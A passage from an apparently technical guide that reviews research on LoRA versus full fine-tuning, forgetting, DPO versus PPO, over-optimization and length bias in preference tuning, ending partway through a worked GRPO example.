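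On raw code, full fine-tuning reached 21.8% after 4 billion tokens, while the adapter needed 20 billion to do about as well. On questions and answers, the rank-256 adapter caught up with full fine-tuning. Smaller adapters came close only in mathematics, where rank 64 reached 62.4%. On code, after four passes over the data, rank 64 scored 41.7% and rank 16 scored 35.8%. Most LoRA recipes use ranks between 8 and 64, so anyone who uses them to teach a model to program loses a noticeable amount of performance.

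The adapters also forgot less. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on code questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% and the rank-64 model 50.9%. The rank-64 model had learned less code, so some of that difference is expected, but the rank-256 model matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

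LoRA also preserved more variety than full fine-tuning. When the researchers sampled 50 solutions to each programming problem, the original model produced the most distinct solutions, the LoRA model produced fewer, and the fully fine-tuned model produced the fewest.

Code and mathematics are demanding tests of an adapter. When Biderman and colleagues instead trained on Tulu-v2-mix, a broad collection of conversations and instructions, even lower-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning on MT-Bench, GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. People who tune chat assistants on a workstation mostly use this kind of data.

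### Intruder dimensions

Two models can score the same on a task even though training changed their weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate channels, to look for such differences. Each channel takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a strength called a singular value, and writes the result along one direction in the output. The input and output directions are called singular vectors.

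Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing channels. LoRA added strong new ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. A singular vector $y_j$ of the tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. An intruder can't be at right angles to all the original vectors, because together they span the whole space. It can be a thin mixture of very many of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector composed equally of all 4,096 originals has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

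The researchers checked the ten strongest singular vectors in every matrix. In Llama 2 models trained by Biderman's team, adapters up to at least rank 256 introduced intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning almost never did. A mathematics model trained with a rank-2,048 adapter had none, which suggests that confining the whole change to a few directions helps create them.

Intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting. To test this, the team weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix of trained models. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original singular vector of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit did not come just from shrinking the weights.

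LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of these experiments. It forgot less on RoBERTa, a small text-classification model, even though both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task. But when the team raised LoRA's learning rate, LoRA produced more intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

The result also reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and the LoRA models lost earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned one. Merging a supervised fine-tuning adapter before DPO is the same procedure with two stages. Two stages should do less harm than six, but the risk is a reason to test the merged model's general abilities before starting DPO.

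### When adapters keep up

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published a wider set of experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with adapter ranks from 1 to 512. The lab searched for the best learning rate in every condition. The supervised runs used one dataset of general instructions and one of worked reasoning, and the lab compared losses instead of benchmark scores because losses give cleaner curves.

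High-rank adapters followed nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first, then began to learn more slowly at a point that depended on their rank.

One condition for matching full fine-tuning is that adapters cover all the layers. A layer contains attention matrices, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token and hold most of the weights. The original LoRA paper recommended adapters on the attention matrices only. In the new experiments, attention-only adapters learned more slowly than feed-forward adapters, even with about the same number of adapter weights. For example, rank 256 on the attention matrices did worse than rank 128 on the feed-forward matrices. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones did not improve results further.

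The adapter also needs enough capacity for the dataset. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and typical losses suggest that memorizing a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. By this rough estimate, a rank-256 adapter on Llama 2 7B, with about 640 million weights, can store 1.3 billion bits. The 20 billion tokens of raw code in Biderman's experiment may contain up to 20 billion bits, so it makes sense that the adapter fell behind.

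The estimate works less well for the code questions. They contain at most about 73 million bits, and a rank-16 adapter can hold 80 million, yet it scored 14 points below full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab says it can't yet predict precisely when LoRA will match full fine-tuning. For supervised fine-tuning, Hugging Face's guide to the lab's experiments recommends a rank of 256.

To match full fine-tuning, LoRA also needs the higher learning rate described earlier. In a fit to results from 14 models, LoRA's best rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab suggests a ratio of 15 for runs of under about 100 updates, based only on anecdotal evidence. One pass over 1,900 preference pairs in batches of 32 takes 60 updates, so a small DPO project could fall into that range.

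Large batches are an exception. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as the batch grew, and a higher rank didn't help. This is probably because a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so this is rarely a reason to avoid LoRA. But gradient accumulation increases the effective batch size, even if the GPU processes one pair at a time. In its guide, Hugging Face recommends keeping it below 32.

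Researchers disagree on how to set $\alpha$, the strength of the adapter's correction, when the rank is high. Biderman and colleagues say it is crucial to set $\alpha$ to twice the rank. At rank 256, they found that an $\alpha$ of 512 worked much better than 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines Lab used an $\alpha$ of 32 at all ranks and could not improve on it. The two recommendations coincide at rank 16, where twice the rank is 32.

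### One bit per episode

Reinforcement learning asks much less of an adapter than supervised fine-tuning, according to an argument by Thinking Machines Lab. In a policy-gradient method, the kind used in the experiments, the model writes an answer and receives a reward for it. Subtracting the average reward of several answers to the same problem gives the answer's advantage, $A$. The update is then

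$$G = A\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right depends only on the model and the answer it has just written, not on the reward. So all the new information about which answers are good enters through the single number $A$. If $A$ can take $B$ distinguishable values, it carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits, which is 1 bit if answers are only marked as better or worse than average. An episode (one answer and its reward) contributes about that much information, however many tokens the answer has.

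In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with 32 answers per problem. Those 320,000 answers supplied about 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has around 3 million weights, nearly ten times the number of bits. Supervised fine-tuning on 320,000 answers of a thousand tokens each could supply up to 320 million bits.

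The experiments supported the argument. On MATH and GSM8K, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of reinforcement learning. In a larger test on harder problems, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model made almost identical progress at different ranks. Hugging Face's guide also reports a reproduction on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, in which the average reward with a rank-1 adapter closely matched that of full fine-tuning throughout 500 updates.

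But the bit count is only an upper limit on how much a model can learn from the reward. If every answer to a problem fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Even if the adapter has room for the information, training may not find the right low-rank change. The experiments provide evidence that it does, but only for mathematics with checkable answers. The limit also applies only to policy-gradient methods. With a method that also trained it to predict its surroundings, the model could learn more from each episode and might need a larger adapter.

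### How far the learning rate explains the dispute

Biderman and colleagues searched for good learning rates, so a badly chosen rate can't easily explain why small adapters did poorly on code. The choice of learning rate explains more of the disagreement about forgetting.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pointed out in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that a learning-rate search usually ends by choosing the rate that scores best on the new task. A model trained at a lower rate may learn almost as much and forget much less. The researchers kept every result from the search, including checkpoints saved partway through training, and plotted how much each model had learned against how much it had forgotten. In their GPT-2 tests, a fully fine-tuned checkpoint forgot less than every LoRA checkpoint and learned at least as much. When they kept only the best-scoring rate for each method, they saw the pattern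 that Biderman's team had reported.

Full fine-tuning did better than a low-rank adapter when it used the same optimizer as pretraining. The study compared AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with a newer optimizer called Muon. A GPT-2 model pretrained with AdamW forgot less when it was also fine-tuned with AdamW, and one pretrained with Muon did better when fine-tuned with Muon. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how optimizers affect a model's internal activations. In their account, AdamW produces sparser activations, for example, and further updates from the same optimizer interfere less with what the model has already learned.

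The evidence that this also applies to larger models is limited. Liu and colleagues tested only one, Llama 2 7B, on the maths questions that Biderman's team had used, and maths was already where full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. They tested code, where LoRA had looked better, only on GPT-2. For someone with one graphics card, the lesson is to save a few checkpoints and try a lower learning rate before concluding that forgetting is unavoidable.

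Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT, an older text classifier, on four tasks in sequence. Earlier tasks lost an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 points with LoRA, which seems to contradict the sequential results of Shuttleworth's team. But both methods used the same learning rate, 0.00002, which can make such a comparison very misleading, and the adapters covered only part of the attention matrices. Final accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA.

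Adding back the accuracy lost to forgetting suggests that accuracy just after training on each task averaged about 79% with full fine-tuning and 60% with LoRA. Always choosing the more common label would also score about 60% on these four tests. The LoRA models had probably learned very little, so they had little to forget.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, October 2026) gives a cleaner example of what tuning the learning rate can do. The study trained two models to label users' requests as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right like a chat model. Each had 400 million weights, and most conditions had 15 runs with different random seeds. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 points whenever the models trained on the label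 alone.

The team then ran the same learning-rate search for both methods on the encoder. The gap closed, and the two methods were equivalent within a margin the team had set beforehand. This is stronger evidence of equivalence than a statistically insignificant difference, which a small or noisy experiment can easily produce. The team did not repeat the search on the decoder, the type of model that matters for preference tuning.

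Training a LoRA model to add a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points and closed the gap with full fine-tuning, without changing the learning rate. Adding a meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help. So a LoRA user with disappointing results may gain as much from better training examples as from more adapter weights.

### Do newer kinds of adapter do better?

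Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA to close the gap with full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 of them in more than 3,000 experiments on text generation, language understanding and image classification. The learning rate affected results more than any other setting. With good settings, ordinary LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

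Many published gains may therefore come from comparing a tuned new method with an untuned old one. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that introduced such methods. Only seven clearly documented that they had chosen the learning rate from at least three options, using separate validation data, for both the new method and its main competitor. Only nine reported repeated runs of both methods and the resulting uncertainty.

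Li and colleagues then compared six methods themselves. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 examples each of mathematics and code, chose a separate learning rate for each method, and repeated the runs with three seeds. They also tested the methods on an image generator. They measured forgetting in the language models by how much worse the models became at predicting Wikipedia text.

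| Method | How it changes a matrix |
|---|---|
| LoRA | adds a low-rank correction that starts at zero |
| DoRA | learns the length and direction of each row separately |
| PiSSA | starts the adapter from the matrix's strongest channels |
| MiLoRA | starts the adapter from its weakest channels |
| OFT | rotates blocks of the matrix |
| HRA | applies a series of reflections |

Task scores were often close. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, and its task scores remained competitive. DoRA had higher average task scores than LoRA in most comparisons, but usually with somewhat more forgetting. PiSSA often led to more forgetting.

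In the same study, Li and colleagues restored different parts of the tuned matrices to their original state. For all six methods, restoring the strongest channels undid the most forgetting. PiSSA makes most of its useful changes in those channels, which fits its results. The restoration result also agrees with the work on intruder dimensions, where strong new channels caused the damage. OFT and HRA are designed to preserve a matrix's original structure, but preserving it more closely did not reliably reduce forgetting.

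A user can also penalize forgetting directly. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) presents LaLoRA, which uses sample data to estimate which changes would harm earlier abilities most, then penalizes those changes during training. This improved scores on the original abilities by roughly 4 points over ordinary LoRA. A stronger penalty preserved more of those abilities, but the model learned less or took longer to learn. For most people with one GPU, ordinary LoRA is the sensible first choice, and any spare time is better spent trying different learning rates than trying LoRA variants.

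### What 4-bit weights cost in quality

Early tests of QLoRA gave conflicting results. Dettmers and colleagues found that it matched full fine-tuning on MMLU for Llama models with 7 to 65 billion weights, according to Biderman and colleagues. The team behind Tulu 2, a family of open chat models from late 2023, found that QLoRA fell short. They trained Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on Tulu-v2-mix and tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and open-ended answers. Shuttleworth and colleagues cite the Tulu 2 work as evidence that LoRA has trouble matching full fine-tuning on long texts.

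The results may disagree partly because they come from different tests. MMLU requires the model to choose one of four options, so a small error in the probabilities often leaves the choice unchanged. In a long answer, the model makes hundreds of choices, and a poor one early on affects everything after it. Preference tuning is mainly meant to improve long answers, so a good MMLU score after QLoRA is only weak evidence that the model writes them well.

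Neither comparison isolates the effect of 4-bit storage, because QLoRA also restricts training to an adapter. When Biderman and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA on Tulu-v2-mix, it matched full fine-tuning at 7 billion weights. The compression could explain QLoRA's shortfall in Tulu 2, but so could the adapter settings, because the two teams used different settings and partly different benchmarks.

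A direct test would train the same adapter on 4-bit and 16-bit weights and change nothing else. Pandey tried 4-bit weights in preliminary runs on BERT and found that accuracy held up. But those runs used only 200 validation examples per task, so an accuracy of 60% would have a sampling error of about 3.5 points. Classification results are also weak evidence about the quality of long answers. How much 4-bit training harms today's chat models therefore remains uncertain, and anyone with enough memory can avoid the risk by keeping the weights at 16 bits.

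### What this means for DPO

None of these studies compared LoRA with full fine-tuning under DPO. They trained models on example answers, class labels or rewards, so their results apply to preference tuning only by analogy.

The bit-counting argument gives some reason to think a low-rank adapter has enough capacity for preference tuning. A preference label records which of two given answers is better, which is at most 1 bit. The answers contain far more information, but DPO uses them only in contrast with each other. If the labels were random, the updates in the two directions would cancel on average and the model would learn nothing useful. By this count, 60,000 pairs supply at most 60,000 bits about people's preferences, while a rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has 44 million weights.

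This estimate has the same weakness as the one for reinforcement learning, because an adapter can have enough capacity for the information and still learn it poorly. It also doesn't cover ORPO's supervised term or the supervised stage before DPO, which need about as much capacity as any other supervised fine-tuning.

The spare memory on a 24 GB card can be used for a higher adapter rank or for more precise frozen weights. In the earlier budget for DPO with QLoRA, raising the rank from 16 to 256 increases the total from 10.5 to about 21 GB. Keeping rank 16 and storing the frozen weights at 16 bits takes about the same. The evidence favors the higher rank for supervised training on a large set of code examples. For DPO, 16-bit weights look like the better use of the memory because the labels carry so little information, although none of these studies compared the two options directly.

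## What is lost when training does not sample from the model?

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, even though the model's own answers change with every update. PPO trains on answers the model has just written. In the broadest comparison, DPO scored an average of 0.7 points lower than PPO, but in another study it fell much further behind on hard programming problems. Sampling new answers between rounds of DPO closes part of the gap.

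### How the preferred answer can become less likely

In the earlier example, the reference model gave the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected answer −54. Suppose training moves them to −44 and −60. The log-ratios are then −2 and −6, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.4 and the loss is about 0.513. This is lower than the earlier loss of 0.554, when the preferred answer had risen to −40. Yet the preferred answer is now 0.14 times as likely as before training.

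Probabilities add up to 1, so other text must have become more likely. The preferred answer has 20 tokens, and their typical probability has dropped from 12.2% to 11.1%. At each position, roughly one percentage point has moved to other tokens, which lead to answers nobody has rated. Those answers could be better than the preferred one or nonsense. The loss would be the same either way, because it depends only on the probabilities of the two recorded answers.

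Training is most likely to lower the probability of the preferred answer when the two answers are alike, because they share words and internal features, and an update that pushes the rejected answer down can pull the preferred one down with it. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that DPO made both answers less likely on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. On the 7-billion-weight Mistral model with UltraFeedback, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They suspect the results differ because UltraFeedback's paired answers come from models of different ability and so differ more in meaning, and because the larger model has more capacity to separate them.

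*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect *likelihood displacement* and describes cases where the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could make "Yes" much more likely. When the researchers used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They also developed a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers in each pair are. Removing the most similar pairs before training prevented the failure.

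### Answers outside the dataset

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate the problem with three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B 50% each and never gives C. The dataset contains a single verdict, that A is better than B. If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

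This loss is at its minimum when $b$ is zero, whatever $a$ is. A policy that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always answers A. The RLHF objective rules out the first policy, because its solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward, and C's probability, which is zero in the reference model, stays zero.

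A real language model never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, but the penalty still discourages drift. If the reference model gave C a probability of one in a million, the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 1.2 points for the policy that mostly answers C, compared with 0.07 for always answering A. PPO computes the penalty on answers that the policy generates, so it applies as soon as the policy starts to produce C, whereas DPO computes its log-ratios only for A and B.

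The derivation of DPO still holds, and with enough verdicts on every possible answer, the loss would determine all the probabilities. But a real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Xu and colleagues also proved that any policy PPO finds by fully optimizing a best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss. DPO can therefore make the same mistakes as PPO, plus others that the penalty would have prevented. In a test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, the reward model and DPO both overrated some answers missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept these answers rare.

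### How far DPO falls behind PPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with DPO and, separately, with PPO on five preference datasets. They used the same pairs for each method, at most 60,908 per dataset. Before preference tuning, the model averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Source of the judgements | DPO | PPO |
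|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | votes on a question-and-answer site | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | visitors comparing chatbots | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | paid raters | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO was ahead on all five datasets. Its lead was most consistent in coding, where it averaged 2.9 points and held on every dataset. PPO also led by 2.3 points in safety, but nearly all of that came from the Chatbot Arena data, on which DPO had made the model much less safe. DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness. PPO led by 1.3 points in reasoning, possibly because models trained with it were far more likely to write out their steps.

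Data mattered much more than method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best results came from a version of UltraFeedback that averages separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Ivison and colleagues rank data first in importance, followed by the training algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO.

On UltraFeedback, DPO gained 4.2 points over the starting model and PPO gained 5.4, so someone who can run only DPO gets more than three-quarters of PPO's improvement. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised its gain to 6.0 points, mostly by improving mathematics scores. PPO also beat DPO on Llama 3 8B, averaging 64.9 with a reward model of the same size, compared with 64.1 for DPO.

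PPO can also use prompts for which nobody has collected answers. With the large reward model and questions from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised the model's GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. But adding a broader mix of maths and coding prompts did not improve the overall average, and on Llama 3 lowered it to 58.9.

Xu and colleagues found larger differences. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. For code, they used APPS, a set of programming problems, and measured how often at least one of five attempts passed all the tests. DPO here means iterated DPO, which trains on answers sampled from the model. These are the scores on the easiest group of problems:

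| Code Llama model | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning grew with model size and was absent at 7 billion parameters, the size most people can train at home. On the harder CodeContests problems, ordinary DPO reduced the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to zero, and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO raised the score to 22.4%. The zero suggests that the DPO run broke down, so it is weak evidence of what a well-tuned run would achieve.

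PPO also needed careful tuning. With a standard setup and batches of 64, it lowered the large model's APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A small group could easily have run PPO with the first setup and concluded that DPO was better.

### When fresh answers help, and why

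Sampling new answers from the model during training helps most when the starting model rarely writes the best answers. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with artificial rewards for answer length. In one task, the shortest answers scored best but the starting model seldom wrote them, and training on more recently sampled answers gave faster and better results. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203 tokens, and the age of the answers made little difference.

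Another experiment combined sampling with DPO. The current policy wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. When the best answers were rare, this method beat both ordinary DPO and on-policy reinforcement learning. When they were common, all the methods performed about the same. This suggests that offline pairs may be enough to make a chat model use a tone it already uses often, but that teaching it a habit it rarely shows requires fresh samples. However, rewards for length are much simpler than human preferences.

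It is less obvious why sampling should help, because the reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that online and offline training lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimization and a reward model and policy that can represent exactly the same preferences.

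To find out what breaks this equivalence, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize text. They used DPO's update for both online and offline training, so a difference in optimizers could not explain the results. Their experiments gave evidence against several explanations, including that online training stays closer to the reference model or benefits from a reward model trained on more varied data, but could not rule out that these factors contribute.

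They favour the explanation that recognising a good answer is often simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to learn to recognise good answers, and reinforcement learning then searches among the policies that this simple model rates highly. DPO learns a policy directly from the preference pairs, so it has to search a wider set, including many policies that no simple reward model would rate highly. If this is right, sampling should matter most for tasks such as programming, where checking an answer is much easier than writing one, which fits the coding results of Ivison and colleagues.

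### Training for too long

DPO can also over-optimize, meaning that the model gets worse as training continues even while its training loss improves. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained adapters on UltraFeedback for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and one with 34 billion, then used AlpacaEval 2 to compare each model's answers with those of its starting model. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs (passes over the data) and then fell substantially.

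The usual remedy is to watch the loss on held-out pairs and stop when it is lowest. In these experiments, that picked a worse checkpoint, because checkpoints with higher held-out loss tended to have better win rates. The loss doesn't measure the quality of the answers the model writes, and it can rise even when the model ranks every pair as before. Suppose a model ranks 80% of held-out pairs correctly, with a margin of 0.5 on those pairs and −0.5 on the others, for an average loss of 0.574. If further training widens the margins to 3 and −3, the loss rises to 0.649.

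Barla and colleagues propose a method called PEPO, which splits the dataset into parts and trains a separate adapter on each. To generate text, the practical version takes the lowest probability that any adapter gives each token and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose two adapters give three tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Lower value | Rescaled |
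|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 10% | 14% |

Averaging the adapters would give C 25%, but PEPO gives it 14% because only one adapter favours it. An accidental preference learned from one part of the data therefore has less influence. With two adapters for the 7-billion-weight models and three for Llama, win rates rose and then levelled off. At its best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons on Llama and 87.2% on Mistral, while the better of two other methods for limiting over-optimization won 70.7% and 82.8%.

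PEPO suits a small graphics card because all the adapters share one frozen model. Each adapter trains on only part of the data, so training them one after another takes about as much computation as ordinary DPO. Generation is slower because every token requires a run with each adapter, and the result is not a single model that can be trained further. Using too many adapters also lowers quality because each has less data to learn from. PEPO's mathematical guarantee covers small tables of prompts and answers, not neural networks.

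Early stopping seems feasible for a small project, although Barla and colleagues argue that it is not an option because nobody can monitor the win rate during training. A user can save a checkpoint after each epoch, generate answers to a few hundred new prompts and compare them. This takes time and a reliable judge, but it measures the quality of the generated answers, which the evaluation loss misses.

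### Longer answers and the judges that reward them

DPO often makes answers longer. Earlier research cited by Tajwar and colleagues found that preference labels usually favour longer answers, and DPO sums log-ratios over an answer's tokens. Suppose the preferred answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200. An update that made every token in both answers about 2% more likely would raise their log-ratios by 8 and 4. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin would grow by 0.4, although the update did not distinguish good content from bad.

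Park, Rafailov and colleagues found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that DPO exploited length heavily, and they linked this to answers outside the training data. If the model starts to write longer answers than any in the dataset, no label can show that they are too long. Adding a length penalty to the loss reduced the problem while preserving most of the improvement in quality. PPO can exploit length too, since a reward model trained on the same labels learns the same preference for longer answers.

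LLM judges made this harder to notice because they also tend to favour long answers. On AlpacaEval, one GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when asked to answer briefly and 64.3% when asked to answer at length. Length-Controlled AlpacaEval introduced an adjusted win rate, which estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Early DPO results without such an adjustment may therefore overstate the improvement.

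Even an adjusted score from a judge needs to be checked against other tests. When Ivison and colleagues continued PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while scores on GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell.

### Sampling new answers between rounds

Iterated DPO replaces old answers with new ones each round, without running PPO. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model, LLM judge or automatic check picks a better and a worse one. DPO trains on these pairs, and the next round starts from the updated model. Because training within each round is offline, the judge and the model being trained never have to share GPU memory.

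Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. Helpfulness is scored relative to an existing model, so a negative number means the trained model was less helpful than that one.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO after general fine-tuning | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe answers from the dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
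| The same, without pairs in which both answers were unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Iterated DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on the safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |

First fine-tuning the model on the dataset brought it closer to the answers it would learn from, and removing doubtful pairs helped further. Two rounds of iterated DPO matched PPO on safety, at 99.7%, but the answers were still much less helpful than PPO's. On HH-RLHF, an independent reward model scored ordinary DPO at 0.611, iterated DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718, so sampling closed about 63% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. On coding, however, iterated DPO stayed below supervised fine-tuning at every model size.

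The model does not need to generate new answers after every update. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared offline DPO with versions that sampled new answers continuously or only at intervals, on both maths problems and open-ended instructions. Sampling at intervals worked about as well as sampling continuously, and both clearly beat offline DPO.

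The school maths project in *How to align open LLMs in 2025 with DPO* amounts to one round of sampling from the model and training on the results. About 62% of its 5,000 problems produced no preference pair because the model's solutions were all correct or all incorrect. DPO on the 1,900 pairs from the remaining problems took about an hour on an H100. The guide didn't run the same training on another model's answers, so the model's gain on GSM8K doesn't show how much training on its own samples contributed.

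Two answers freshly sampled from the same model are often more alike than answers from different models, and similar pairs are the most likely to lower the probability of the preferred answer in training. It therefore makes sense to discard near-duplicates and pairs with almost equal scores. A faulty judge can also repeat its mistakes in every round, so the final test should use a different judge or prompts with checkable answers.

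### What recent open recipes use

Developers with much larger budgets have also kept a preference stage. Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, used DPO for preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Five months earlier, Ivison and colleagues, several of them at the same institute, had recommended PPO with a large reward model. Tulu 3's preference data combined answers from its own supervised model with answers from many other models, and GPT-4o rated them.

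The team's ablations, which change one part of the recipe at a time, supported both choices. Adding the model's own answers worked better than using only those of other models. A version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length outperformed ordinary DPO, SimPO and PPO in these tests, but the team did not tune PPO as thoroughly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the benchmark average from 60.4 to 64.4, and the final reinforcement learning stage raised it to 64.8.

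Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from July 2025, was trained with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO that gives more control over whether the preferred answer's probability rises or falls. The data came from Tulu 3 and from pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. The model performed worse on long texts after this training. The team recovered the lost performance by merging the trained model with an earlier checkpoint, which got 10% of the weight.

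The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, also used DPO on pairs of answers from a large and a small Qwen3 model, followed by reinforcement learning. DPO on these pairs helped, although further supervised training on the large model's answers alone did not. The difference between the answers was therefore useful even when the better answer was not worth copying, as *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* had proposed. For Olmo 3's chat version, the team also limited the difference in length between the two answers so that the model would not learn to prefer long ones.

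Neither answer in these Qwen3 pairs came from the model under training, so DPO can work without fresh samples. A large and consistent difference in quality between the two answers can make up for some of the mismatch with the model's own output, and published pairs are free to reuse. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 nevertheless sampled from the model in their final stage, where software could check the answers. In Tulu 3, that stage added only 0.4 points to the overall average but raised the 8-billion-weight model's GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%.

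## Can reinforcement learning also run on a workstation?

Reinforcement learning fits on a workstation if the model is small and a program can check its answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops PPO's value model, and with an adapter its training step needs about as much memory as DPO's. But the model has to keep writing new answers during training, a step that DPO avoids.

### One GRPO update

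DeepSeek's 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which became widely known in January 2025 through the company's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and a program or a reward model scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

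Suppose the policy answers a maths problem four times, and a checking program gives the answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
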